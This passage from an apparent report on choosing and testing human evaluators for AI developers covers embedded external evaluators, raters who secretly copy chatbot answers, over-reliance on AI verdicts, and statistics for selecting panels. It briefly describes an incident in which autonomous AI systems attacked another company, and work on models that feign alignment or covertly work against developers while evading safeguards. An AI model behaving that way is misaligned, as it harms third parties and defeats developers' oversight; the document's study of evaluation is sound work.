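Red-teamers also can't find a flaw in something they never get to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Anyone who tested only the finished model would have had a detection rate of zero for that failure, however skilled they were. They would also miss risks that depend on a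 company's internal monitoring and procedures.

A report on a search that found nothing should describe the search in as much detail as a report on one that found ten flaws. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, the tools available to it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Adding the searchers' results on planted flaws would be useful, because without them a reader can't tell how likely the search was to succeed.

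### How Anthropic and OpenAI select outside evaluators

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving outside evaluators access to internal models and information. Their public statements give some idea of how developers choose evaluators. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that evaluators need expertise and independence. Expertise includes knowing how evaluations can go wrong, for instance because a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Independence means that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

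Anthropic gave the closest access, similar to an employee's, to a team from METR, a non-profit that had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) emphasises Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge is relevant, but finding hidden flaws in a model is a different skill. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

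In November, OpenAI announced four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of most of the assessors' tasks.

| Organisation | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to help monitor and correct training |
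| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed |
| Transluce | Review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

Previous work with the company also seems to have played a part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the project builds on its earlier research with OpenAI, and METR had recently tested OpenAI's monitoring. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

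These are sensible requirements, but none of them measures how many flaws a person finds. Past work is the most informative if the evaluator found problems that the company had missed and later confirmed. But a company that keeps choosing familiar partners may end up with evaluators who search the same way as its own staff. Both companies could test for this by giving evaluators a model with planted flaws, or by having them search the same model as an internal team and comparing the findings.

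Critics have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who could tell them what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce, which is taking no payment from OpenAI for the project, plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know where it couldn't look if its six-week search finds little.

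## Assessing raters who work with AI assistance

The earlier tests treat a verdict as evidence about the person who gave it. If raters consult an AI tool, some of their verdicts are the tool's. A reviewer who pastes each proposal into a chatbot and submits the answer will look consistent as long as the chatbot's answers are stable, and will agree with every colleague who does the same.

### How copying raises consistency and agreement

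Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions about a subject they know nothing about, and "yes" is right half the time. If both guess, they agree on 50 per cent of the questions. Suppose they then share an AI assistant, and each copies its answers on a random half of the questions and guesses the rest. Both copy on a quarter of the questions, where they always agree. On the other three-quarters at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time. Overall they agree on 25 + 37.5, or 62.5 per cent of the questions. If the assistant is right 60 per cent of the time, each rater is right on 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50, or 55 per cent.

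If each rater copies a share *k* of the answers and the assistant is right with probability *t*, then

agreement = (1 + *k*²)/2

accuracy = *kt* + (1 − *k*)/2

The last column shows the accuracy a developer would infer by putting three such raters' agreement rates into the consensus theory formula, which assumes that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Share copied | Agreement | Real accuracy | Inferred accuracy |
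|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 55% | 75% |
| 80% | 82% | 58% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Raters who always copy the tool agree perfectly with each other and are as accurate as the tool. The agreement formula also gives the share of verdicts that one rater repeats in a second session, if the tool's answers stay the same and the rater again chooses at random which answers to copy. People probably turn to the tool for the questions they find hard. If both raters copy on the same half of the questions, they agree on 75 per cent of all the questions but are right on only 55 per cent. A software update between the two sessions instead makes a rater who always copies look inconsistent.

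When raters use an AI tool, seed questions measure the combined accuracy of the rater and the tool. If the tool gets 95 per cent of the seeds right, a rater who simply copies its answers will also score 95 per cent, and the developer cannot tell from that score how well the rater would do where the tool fails.

### Raters who don't say they use AI

A developer assessing a rater may unknowingly be testing the rater's AI tool instead. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*, their work was to assess users' prompts and chatbot responses, and three contractors described the practice. The project's rules banned ChatGPT, the writing aid Grammarly and AI detectors, according to International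 Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). These reports establish that some paid raters use AI to do their work, but not how many.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated how common AI use is among paid survey respondents. In mid-2025 they ran a five-minute survey about drones on two recruitment sites and recorded what people copied and pasted. They suspected AI use in 8 per cent of 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. All respondents had approval ratings above 98 per cent, so requiring a high rating didn't prevent suspected AI use. None of the Prolific respondents admitted using AI, even though the survey promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. The suspected answers also resembled one another more than the rest did, as one would expect if they came from a few similar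 tools.

These figures are estimates, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI. They also cover only written answers. The same detection method could easily miss a rater who reads a chatbot's assessment in another window and then clicks "4 out of 5", because that rater pastes nothing into the form.

For ratings, a developer could detect people who copy a chatbot's answers by using seed questions that popular chatbots get wrong. Suppose honest raters get 60 per cent of these right. On ten questions, an honest rater has about a 1 per cent chance of scoring two or less, while someone who copies a chatbot will score close to zero. But questions that chatbots get wrong may be hard for people too. If honest raters are right only 40 per cent of the time, about 17 per cent of them will score two or less. Before accusing anyone, the developer should therefore watch a few people answer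 the questions without AI to find out how honest raters do.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Raters can also use AI openly. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers to real users. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the correct answer. The AI rater was a version of Gemini that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as its confidence. They recruited the human raters from Prolific without selecting them for skill at checking facts.

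The AI was more accurate than the raters overall, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower. On these it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of the raters. Jain and colleagues therefore tried routing, in which people judge these low-confidence sentences and the AI judges the rest.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
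|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided raters judging the 280 | 89.3% |
| AI, with raters who saw its evidence judging the uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

An appendix gives the majority vote as 84.7 per cent, still below the AI. Routing sentences to unaided raters corrected a net total of about 30. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Raters from the earlier experiments could take part in the last one, so some of its improvement may have come from practice.

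With routing, a rater's skill on the other 1,638 sentences contributes nothing, because the AI handles those. Developers should therefore choose raters by testing candidates on items where the AI's confidence is low.

### Help that misleads

Jain and colleagues also compared ten groups of raters, nine of which each received a different kind of help and one of which received none. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences for three of these groups. The 45 per cent figure is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

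| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Researchers call the second effect *over-reliance*. It occurred despite a warning in the instructions that the AI could be mistaken and a bonus of an hour's pay for 80 per cent accuracy. Neither effect is visible in the overall score, which was 69.8 per cent with assistance and 67.3 per cent without.

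Showing only the search results and evidence was the one kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). With nine comparisons, though, the chance of at least one p-value that low by luck is roughly one in five. The evidence for over-reliance is much stronger (*p* < 0.001).

AI assistance also affects raters differently as they gain experience. In a later round, many raters had done similar work before, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1 per cent. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0 per cent. Developers therefore can't assume that a tool that helped raters in an early test will still help them months later.

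### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* examined whether raters catch an AI tool's mistakes when they have time to look things up. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer before seeing an answer from the AI model GPT-4, after seeing it, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

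After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many took the absence of contradictory information as confirmation. One participant who couldn't settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Half of the participants also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. They got 73 per cent of the questions right, compared with 74 per cent for the others and 75 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

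*Confirmation bias* also reports on ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 and 6 in the assisted groups. On 48 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points among equally skilled people. The assisted scores were therefore almost useless for identifying skilled raters, while the unaided scores were probably informative. Two of the ten scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 assisted participants, and two others scored 50 and 58. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the same answers made good and bad raters score alike.

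### Why earlier results looked better

*Confirmation bias* also reanalysed the transcripts of Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching trial, in which people with an unreliable assistant had outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. Longer conversations were also associated with wrong answers in a repeat of the trial with a stronger model.

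This suggests that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's. Suppose a rater knows 20 per cent of the answers and copies a tool that is right 75 per cent of the time on the rest. The rater will score 20 + 0.8 × 75, or 80 per cent, beating both the tool and their own unaided score of 60 without evaluating any arguments. Once the tool correctly answers every question the rater knows, the rater no longer outscores it.

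The reanalysis makes this explanation likely but doesn't prove it, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation also doesn't account for the results on questions about long texts, where participants had no time to read the whole text and conversation length made no difference.

### Whether confidence rises faster than accuracy

In a preliminary experiment for *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered similar questions after chatting with an older model, GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent. The typical probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53 to 81 per cent, although that answer was right only 75 per cent of the time. This typical probability comes from averaging log-odds, which gives extreme answers extra weight, so it may somewhat exaggerate their overconfidence.

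Two other studies suggest the same, though their participants were not rating AI outputs. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, had 85 people use an AI system for two learning tasks and found that effort, confidence and learning diverged. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed an AI system's expressed confidence and stayed high after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. A developer who wants to measure a rater's own calibration should therefore do so before the rater receives any AI help.

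People who start out confident may make too little use of AI assistance. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing an AI model's answer improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points less for participants with above-median confidence than for the others. The more confident participants seem to have been less willing to revise their first judgments.

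### The override and deferral test

To separate a rater's competence from the tool's, a developer can collect two verdicts from the rater on each of a set of seed questions. The rater first judges the question without the tool, then sees the tool's verdict and judges again. The developer arranges for the tool's verdict to be wrong on some questions.

A *correct override* is an item on which the tool is wrong and the rater's final verdict is right. A *wrong deferral* is an item that the rater judged correctly alone and then got wrong after seeing the tool's mistake. The developer should also count how often the rater corrects their own mistake after seeing a correct proposal from the tool. In this example, the tool is right on 80 of 100 proposals.

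| Rater | Right alone | Correct overrides | Wrong deferrals | Own mistakes fixed | Right with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tara | 55 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 11 | 36 of 36 | 80 |
| Uma | 75 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 15 | 14 of 20 | 87 |
| Victor | 75 | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 20 | 75 |

Tara always copies the tool. Her final score beats Victor's, but the developer could get the same 80 verdicts from the tool without paying her. Victor has the best record on overrides and deferrals, but he ignores the tool, including all its good advice. Only Uma both contributes useful judgment of her own and benefits from the tool.

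The specialists in DeepFact followed much the same procedure when an AI agent challenged their labels, and they rejected most of its wrong verdicts. They had to weigh the agent's evidence against their own, which may have made them more careful than raters who see only a verdict.

The test items need to be difficult. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted labelling of subjective text, used four test questions on which earlier annotators had agreed very closely. Such questions can identify raters who haven't understood the labels, but they don't test whether raters override the tool when they should, because items that obvious don't require it.

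The wrong help should also look as good as the right help. To achieve this in an experiment where raters saw arguments for both verdicts, Jain and colleagues ran the AI many times and, for each verdict, chose the output that a separate model rated highest. Developers can also draw on *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. The coding set includes wrong explanations of why flawed solutions are flawed. A rater who accepts one reaches the right verdict without finding the flaw, so the developer should ask for the reason too. Because the collection is public, raters or their tools may already have been exposed to the answers.

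If the tool is wrong far more often than usual, raters will notice and stop trusting it. But a realistic error rate leaves few informative items. Uma made 2 wrong deferrals out of 15, so her true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 38 per cent. The test may also understate how much raters defer in ordinary work, because it has them record a first verdict. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI if they had to decide before seeing its answer. To check this, the developer can show the tool's verdict immediately on a random half of the items.

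A variation works without an answer key. The developer picks the tool's verdict on each proposal by coin toss, then shows the rater the best argument the tool can produce for it. A rater who ignores the tool will match its verdict about half the time, and so will one who accepts every right verdict and rejects every wrong one. A rater who matches it on 80 of 100 proposals defers as much as someone who copies the tool's verdict on 60 and ignores it on the other 40. This measures deference on the hardest proposals, though not competence. The developer must keep the resulting verdicts out of the model's training data.

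### Choosing the person or the pair

If raters will always have the tool at work, the developer will get the accuracy of the person and tool together, and a test without the tool may reject people who use it well. The important comparison is between that combined accuracy and the tool's accuracy alone. Tara and the tool together score 80, which is no better than the tool alone. *Confirmation bias* cites a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the people were more accurate than the AI, the combinations tended to do better than either alone.

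Selecting raters by their joint score with an AI tool can produce a panel that shares the tool's blind spots, and the scores won't reveal this. When the tool is better than most candidates, people who defer to it will tend to outscore people who think for themselves. The joint scores also stop being valid whenever the developer changes the tool.

It seems sensible to test raters together with the tool when the work is routine and the tool is stable, and to give more weight to their unaided skill when they will handle cases where the tool has low confidence. Unaided skill matters most when the tool is closely related to the model under review. If both fail to detect a missing control condition, the error will be caught only by a rater who would have noticed it alone and who won't drop the objection when the tool's output contradicts it.

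## Combining the tests into a selection decision

No single test is enough for choosing reviewers. A developer who relied only on the CWS index would hire Rater C, who scores answers by length, and one who relied only on decision similarity would reject Omar, who catches flaws the others miss. Seed questions avoid both mistakes if they resemble the real work, but good ones are expensive, so it makes sense to remove the weakest candidates with cheap tests and keep the expensive tests for people the developer might hire.

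### The order of the tests

The developer should first split the job into separate questions and write guidelines for answering them. *Thomson* (2026) includes a workflow for expert annotation that checks draft guidelines against a list before any expert uses them. Without this check, a developer may pay specialists before discovering that two of them read the same instruction differently, or may reject a good candidate because of an unclear sentence in the guidelines.

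These are rough costs for reviewers who spend six minutes on a proposal.

| Step | Cost | Whom it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task and try out the guidelines | A few days of staff time, once | Nobody |
| Check CVs and ask what feedback candidates have had on past judgments | 10 minutes per candidate | People without the basic requirements |
| 10 easy seed questions | 1 hour per candidate | People who guess or misunderstand the task |
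| 40 harder seed questions | 4 hours per candidate, plus the answer key | Inaccurate raters |
| 20 proposals scored twice, a month apart | 4 hours per candidate | Haphazard raters |
| Matched pairs, tests with the AI tool, review of dissents | 3 to 5 hours per candidate | Raters who follow an irrelevant rule or copy the tool |
| Hidden seeds and repeats during the job | 5 to 10 per cent of paid work | Raters whose work gets worse |

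Decision similarity requires no extra data, because the developer can calculate it from the verdicts on the seed questions. The answer key takes the most work. If a specialist needs three days per proposal, 40 answers would take 120 days, so most developers will have to rely largely on planted flaws.

The one-hour test of easy questions saves the most time. Giving 50 candidates all the seed questions and repeats would take 450 hours, but if the easy questions come first and remove 30 people, the total falls to 210. With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, someone who gets 95 per cent of easy questions right has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and someone who guesses has a 5 per cent chance of passing. Early pass marks should be lenient like this one, because losses of competent candidates accumulate over the steps. If five steps each independently reject 10 per cent of competent candidates, the developer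 loses 41 per cent of them.

*D2VBench* (2026), which presents a set of everyday value dilemmas for testing AI models, used a similar order. Candidates went through a check of their degrees and experience, then a closed-book theory test with a pass mark of 85 out of 100, and then labelled 50 samples. To qualify, they needed a Cohen's kappa above 0.75 with the answer key, which on balanced yes-or-no labels would mean agreeing on more than 87.5 per cent of items. They also had to have no obvious value biases. On questions about values, that rule and the answer key could each exclude people simply for holding different values from the organisers.

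### Four candidates

Suppose W, X, Y and Z all pass the easy test and answer 40 harder yes-or-no seed questions. The rest of the pool gets 26 right on average. Each candidate also scores each of 20 proposals numerically, twice, and the CWS index comes from those scores.

| Candidate | Seeds right | CWS index | Decision similarity | Mistakes shared with a typical rater | Right when they disagree with a typical rater |
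|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 34 of 40 | 12 | 0.71 | 4 | 84% |
| X | 22 of 40 | 30 | 0.74 | 11 | 31% |
| Y | 33 of 40 | 9 | 0.52 | 1 | 68% |
| Z | 21 of 40 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 6 or 7 | 38% |

The last two columns follow from the others. If a candidate gets *c* questions wrong, a typical rater gets *t* wrong, and they disagree on *d*, then

shared mistakes = (*c* + *t* − *d*) / 2

because *c* + *t* counts every shared mistake twice and every disagreement once. X gets 18 wrong, a typical rater gets 14 wrong, and they disagree on 26 per cent of the 40 questions, or 10.4. They therefore share about 11 mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 6.

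The developer should accept W, who is accurate, consistent, and usually right when disagreeing with the others. W's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71 to 93 per cent, but even 71 is above the pool's average of 65.

X has the highest index and the highest similarity, so a developer without seed questions would probably have hired X first. But X got only 22 seed questions right, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in three. X also makes most of the mistakes that typical raters make, which suggests that X follows the same misleading cue as they do, but more strictly. Matched pairs could show whether that cue is length, formatting or something else. If X can unlearn it, X's consistency would be useful, but X shouldn't rate anything until then.

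Y is about as accurate as W, with scores only one question apart, but disagrees with typical raters almost half the time. Y correctly answers about 13 of the 14 questions that a typical rater gets wrong. Y also gets about 6 wrong that a typical rater gets right, so Y's dissents deserve close review rather than automatic acceptance. For each dissent on a real proposal, Y could write down the specific objection and W could check it. If Y's mistakes are mostly in one subject, such as statistics, the developer can give proposals in that subject to somebody else.

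The developer should decline Z, whose results look like guessing on every measure. Random scores would produce an index close to Z's 1.2, and coin flips would produce the same agreement rate of about half. Z also reported the highest confidence of the four, which would have impressed an interviewer but doesn't outweigh the other results.

### If the seed questions don't resemble the real work

The same results would support much weaker conclusions if the developer had planted only arithmetic errors in short proposals, while the real job is to judge whether an experiment's controls are adequate.

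| Candidate | If the seeds resemble the work | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| W | Accept | Good at arithmetic, so test further |
| X | Probably shares the pool's mistakes | May be poor at arithmetic but good at judging controls |
| Y | Often sees what others miss | May be good at arithmetic but poor at judging controls |
| Z | Decline | Still decline if the repeated scores were for real proposals |

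The developer should then recalculate similarity on real proposals. Suppose Y still disagrees with a typical rater on 48 per cent of them. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong. If Y is wrong on only 17.5 per cent of real proposals, as on the seeds, a typical rater must be wrong on at least 30 per cent. So either the raters in the pool make many mistakes on real proposals, or Y makes more than the seeds suggest.

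To find out which, the developer can pay a specialist to settle a few real proposals on which X and Y disagree. If both are as accurate as they were on the seeds and their mistakes are unrelated, Y would be right on most of five such proposals more than nine times in ten. If X is right on most of them instead, the seeds were misleading.

### Cutoffs and weights

After testing, the developer can set a cutoff and count everyone above it equally, or give better raters more weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a cutoff for *SIQA*, a benchmark on the quality of scientific images. Candidates rated 30 images and needed a rank correlation above 0.8 with the consensus of senior annotators. With so few images, a candidate who scores 0.8 could have a true correlation from about 0.6 to 0.9. A cutoff of 85 per cent on the seed questions would accept W and reject Y over one answer. It would be better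 to give candidates near the cutoff a second test.

Weights avoid this sharp cutoff but require more precise estimates. Log-odds weights based on the seed results would be 1.73 for W, 1.55 for Y, 0.20 for X and 0.10 for Z, but W's accuracy is so uncertain that the correct weight could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.6. In a larger panel, dropping people like X and Z and counting everyone else equally would give much the same verdicts as weighting, and one lucky test would matter less. Weights are more worthwhile once hundreds of seed questions are available, or for numerical forecasts, where Cooke's performance weights have a good record.

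### One rater or a panel

A panel can be more accurate than its best member, but only if the other members are good enough. Suppose W is right 85 per cent of the time, typical raters are right 65 per cent of the time, and everyone's mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote of W and two typical raters is right 81 per cent of the time, which is worse than W alone. Replacing one of the typical raters with Y raises the panel's accuracy to 88 per cent.

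Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, found the same pattern among chiropractors and radiologists who read lower-back X-rays. The researchers formed groups of three, used 70 per cent of the images to identify each group's best member, and compared that person with the group's majority vote on the rest. The majority vote did better only when the three members were similarly accurate.

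For numerical judgments, averaging the estimates of a few good judges often works well. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes research that ranked professional economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average forecast of the top ten was more accurate than the average forecast of all the economists. The Santa Fe Institute reports research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues in which groups of about five to seven were likely to outperform larger ones at choosing between categories, such as possible diagnoses. On a question that most people get wrong, a larger group is more likely to vote for the wrong answer.

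For the two hundred proposals, three reviewers of similar accuracy seem a reasonable choice. They would need 60 hours in total, compared with 20 for one reviewer. A developer who doesn't have that much reviewer time could have W judge every proposal and send only the doubtful ones to a panel.

### Assigning raters by field

The developer could also have specialists judge only the parts of a proposal that they know best, but matching people by job title may achieve little. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) studied doctors and medical students who diagnosed teaching cases online. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. On 166 cases, specialists in the relevant field were right 66.3 per cent of the time, and people from other fields 63.9 per cent. Combining the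 lists of two non-specialists raised accuracy to 77.7 per cent, and combining nine raised it to 85.5. Part of this gain arises because a second doctor can add a diagnosis that the first never considered, whereas a second yes-or-no vote adds no new options.

Mondal and colleagues matched people to items with a different background test for each paper, so the same person could qualify for one paper and not another. Writing ten questions per item is reasonable for a long task but not for a six-minute one.

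*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) goes further and uses specialists who can't answer the whole question. In the paper's example, a cardiologist can't name a patient's disease but can say that it isn't a heart disease. Each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the right answer is in that field. If the specialist says yes, that field's answer is correct; if not, it is ruled out.

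The organiser can use the ruled-out options to estimate how often an AI system is right. If *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option, then

estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90 per cent of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent, because an AI that is wrong 30 per cent of the time will pick the ruled-out option in about a third of its errors, which is 10 per cent of all cases.

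Ruling out one option provides less information than giving the right answer. If *A* is the AI's accuracy, it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* of these partial answers to match the precision of one ordinary answer. That is about 4 in the example, but 71 if there are 16 options and the AI is right only 20 per cent of the time. In a test with 16 industries and an AI about that accurate, the estimate had a standard error of 16 points with partial answers and 7 points with a fifteenth as many ordinary answers.

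Yin and colleagues generated the partial answers from existing answer keys instead of asking specialists, so the experiments tested the statistics but not whether specialists know the limits of their fields. Specialists' mistakes could matter a lot, because the formula multiplies any error in *q* by *K* − 1. In the four-option example, if specialists wrongly said "no" to 10 per cent of the questions whose answers lie in their field, the estimate would fall from 70 to 64 per cent. A developer should therefore test specialists on this judgment, using seed questions from inside and just outside their fields.

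A developer could adapt the idea to research proposals, although these don't come with a list of options from different fields. A statistician could look for fatal flaws in the analysis, a programmer in the code, and a researcher who studies deceptive models in the controls. Each would need to pass a test only on their own part. However, all three could miss a flaw that depends on two parts together. False alarms also add up. If each specialist independently rejects 5 per cent of sound proposals, at least one of them will reject about 14 per cent, so somebody still has to check their objections.

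### A dataset built around one reference rater

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had to choose raters for questions that may never have an answer key. They wanted to test how well AI models judge arguments in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. People can often agree on whether an objection to a moral theory is good even though they rarely settle whether the theory is correct, so the researchers rated critiques of arguments instead of the arguments' conclusions. Each critique got scores from 0 to 1 for qualities such as clarity, correctness and how strongly it damages the argument, and an overall score.

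Emery Cooper was the reference rater and supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, covering nearly all of the 951 critiques. Five other people rated smaller shares without seeing anyone else's scores. Raters could see who or what had written each critique for some early ratings. The form later hid this, but raters could often recognise an AI model's style. When raters differed widely, they discussed why and could add a revised rating, while the original stayed on record. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI raters.

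To measure the differences between raters, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their scores, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. The measure of difference gives half its weight to the overall score and most of the rest to the other qualities.

| Ratings | Average difference from the final group average |
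|---|---|
| Raters' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after rechecking, before discussion | 0.077 |
| Raters' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| The AI model GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Rechecking closed more than a third of the gap between Cooper's first ratings and the final average. Cooper could see AI judgments while rechecking, but felt that most of the benefit came from taking a second look. Rechecking a short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes, making it one of the quickest improvements available.

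Cooper's first ratings were further from the final average than most raters', but the comparison isn't quite fair. Cooper didn't know which critiques were in the test and had rated many of them under earlier versions of the instructions, while the others usually knew they were taking a test. The final average is also an imperfect standard, since it includes each rater's own scores, and people who talk for hours may converge on a mistake.

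### The risk of one trusted standard

Some disagreements remained after discussion. One critique argued that a person born without legs is as unfree to walk as a person whose legs were removed by the government. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed partly about how convincing the example felt, so there may be no correct score. But if Cooper's rating is the standard, a candidate who agrees with the other three looks wrong.

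The same problem can arise when hiring raters for factual questions. Suppose the reference rater is right 85 per cent of the time. A candidate who has learned to imitate that rater perfectly will score 100 per cent, while a candidate who is right 90 per cent of the time and makes unrelated mistakes will score only 78 per cent. The developer would hire the imitator, and the next generation of raters would learn the reference rater's mistakes. Something similar could happen in *TASTE*, where one researcher supplied a large share of the answer key.

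A reference rater is still useful because one careful person applies the instructions more consistently than a changing group, and a small team may have nobody else with enough time. Cooper and colleagues limited the risk by collecting blind second ratings and keeping every original score. A developer could also give the reference rater the same seed questions and hidden repeats as everyone else, have a second person rate a random tenth of the work, and use a different reference rater for each hiring round. When a candidate and the reference rater disagree, someone who doesn't know whose verdict is whose should decide.

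### When raters know the tests

Raters can change how they work once they know what the developer measures. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who judges some share of items carefully and labels the rest at random, and who may choose that share based on how the developer monitors the work. If there are two possible labels and a rater is right 85 per cent of the time when careful, but is careful on only half the items, their real accuracy is 67.5 per cent. If they can recognise the seed questions and judge all of those carefully, they will still score 85 per cent on them.

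Raters can also game the CWS index and the scores for agreeing with colleagues or predicting their ratings. Combining the measures into one published score wouldn't help much, because a group that agreed to rate answers by length would do well on several of them at once.

The developer can tell raters that some items are hidden checks, or seeds, without saying which ones, take the seeds from the same sources as ordinary work, and pay raters a fixed rate. If a rater does much better on seeds than on a random sample of ordinary work that W has re-examined, the rater has probably learned to recognise the seeds.

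### Drift and fatigue

Raters who pass the tests may still get worse on the job. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students' chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Agreement over the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on the scale the researchers used, so a developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed the decline.

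Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend having raters work through each batch in the same period. But people who label the same tweet within a minute may be talking to each other, which could raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. The later batches also overlapped with university deadlines. Nobody had the correct labels, so the study shows a decline in agreement rather than in accuracy.

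Speed was a poor warning sign. The students' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest increase in speed came well before the sharpest fall in agreement. Two of the students did start giving the same label several times in a row more often, which can be a sign of working on autopilot. A developer who uses this check needs a baseline. If *p* is the share of items that get each label, random order produces runs with an average length of

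1 / (1 − Σ*p*²)

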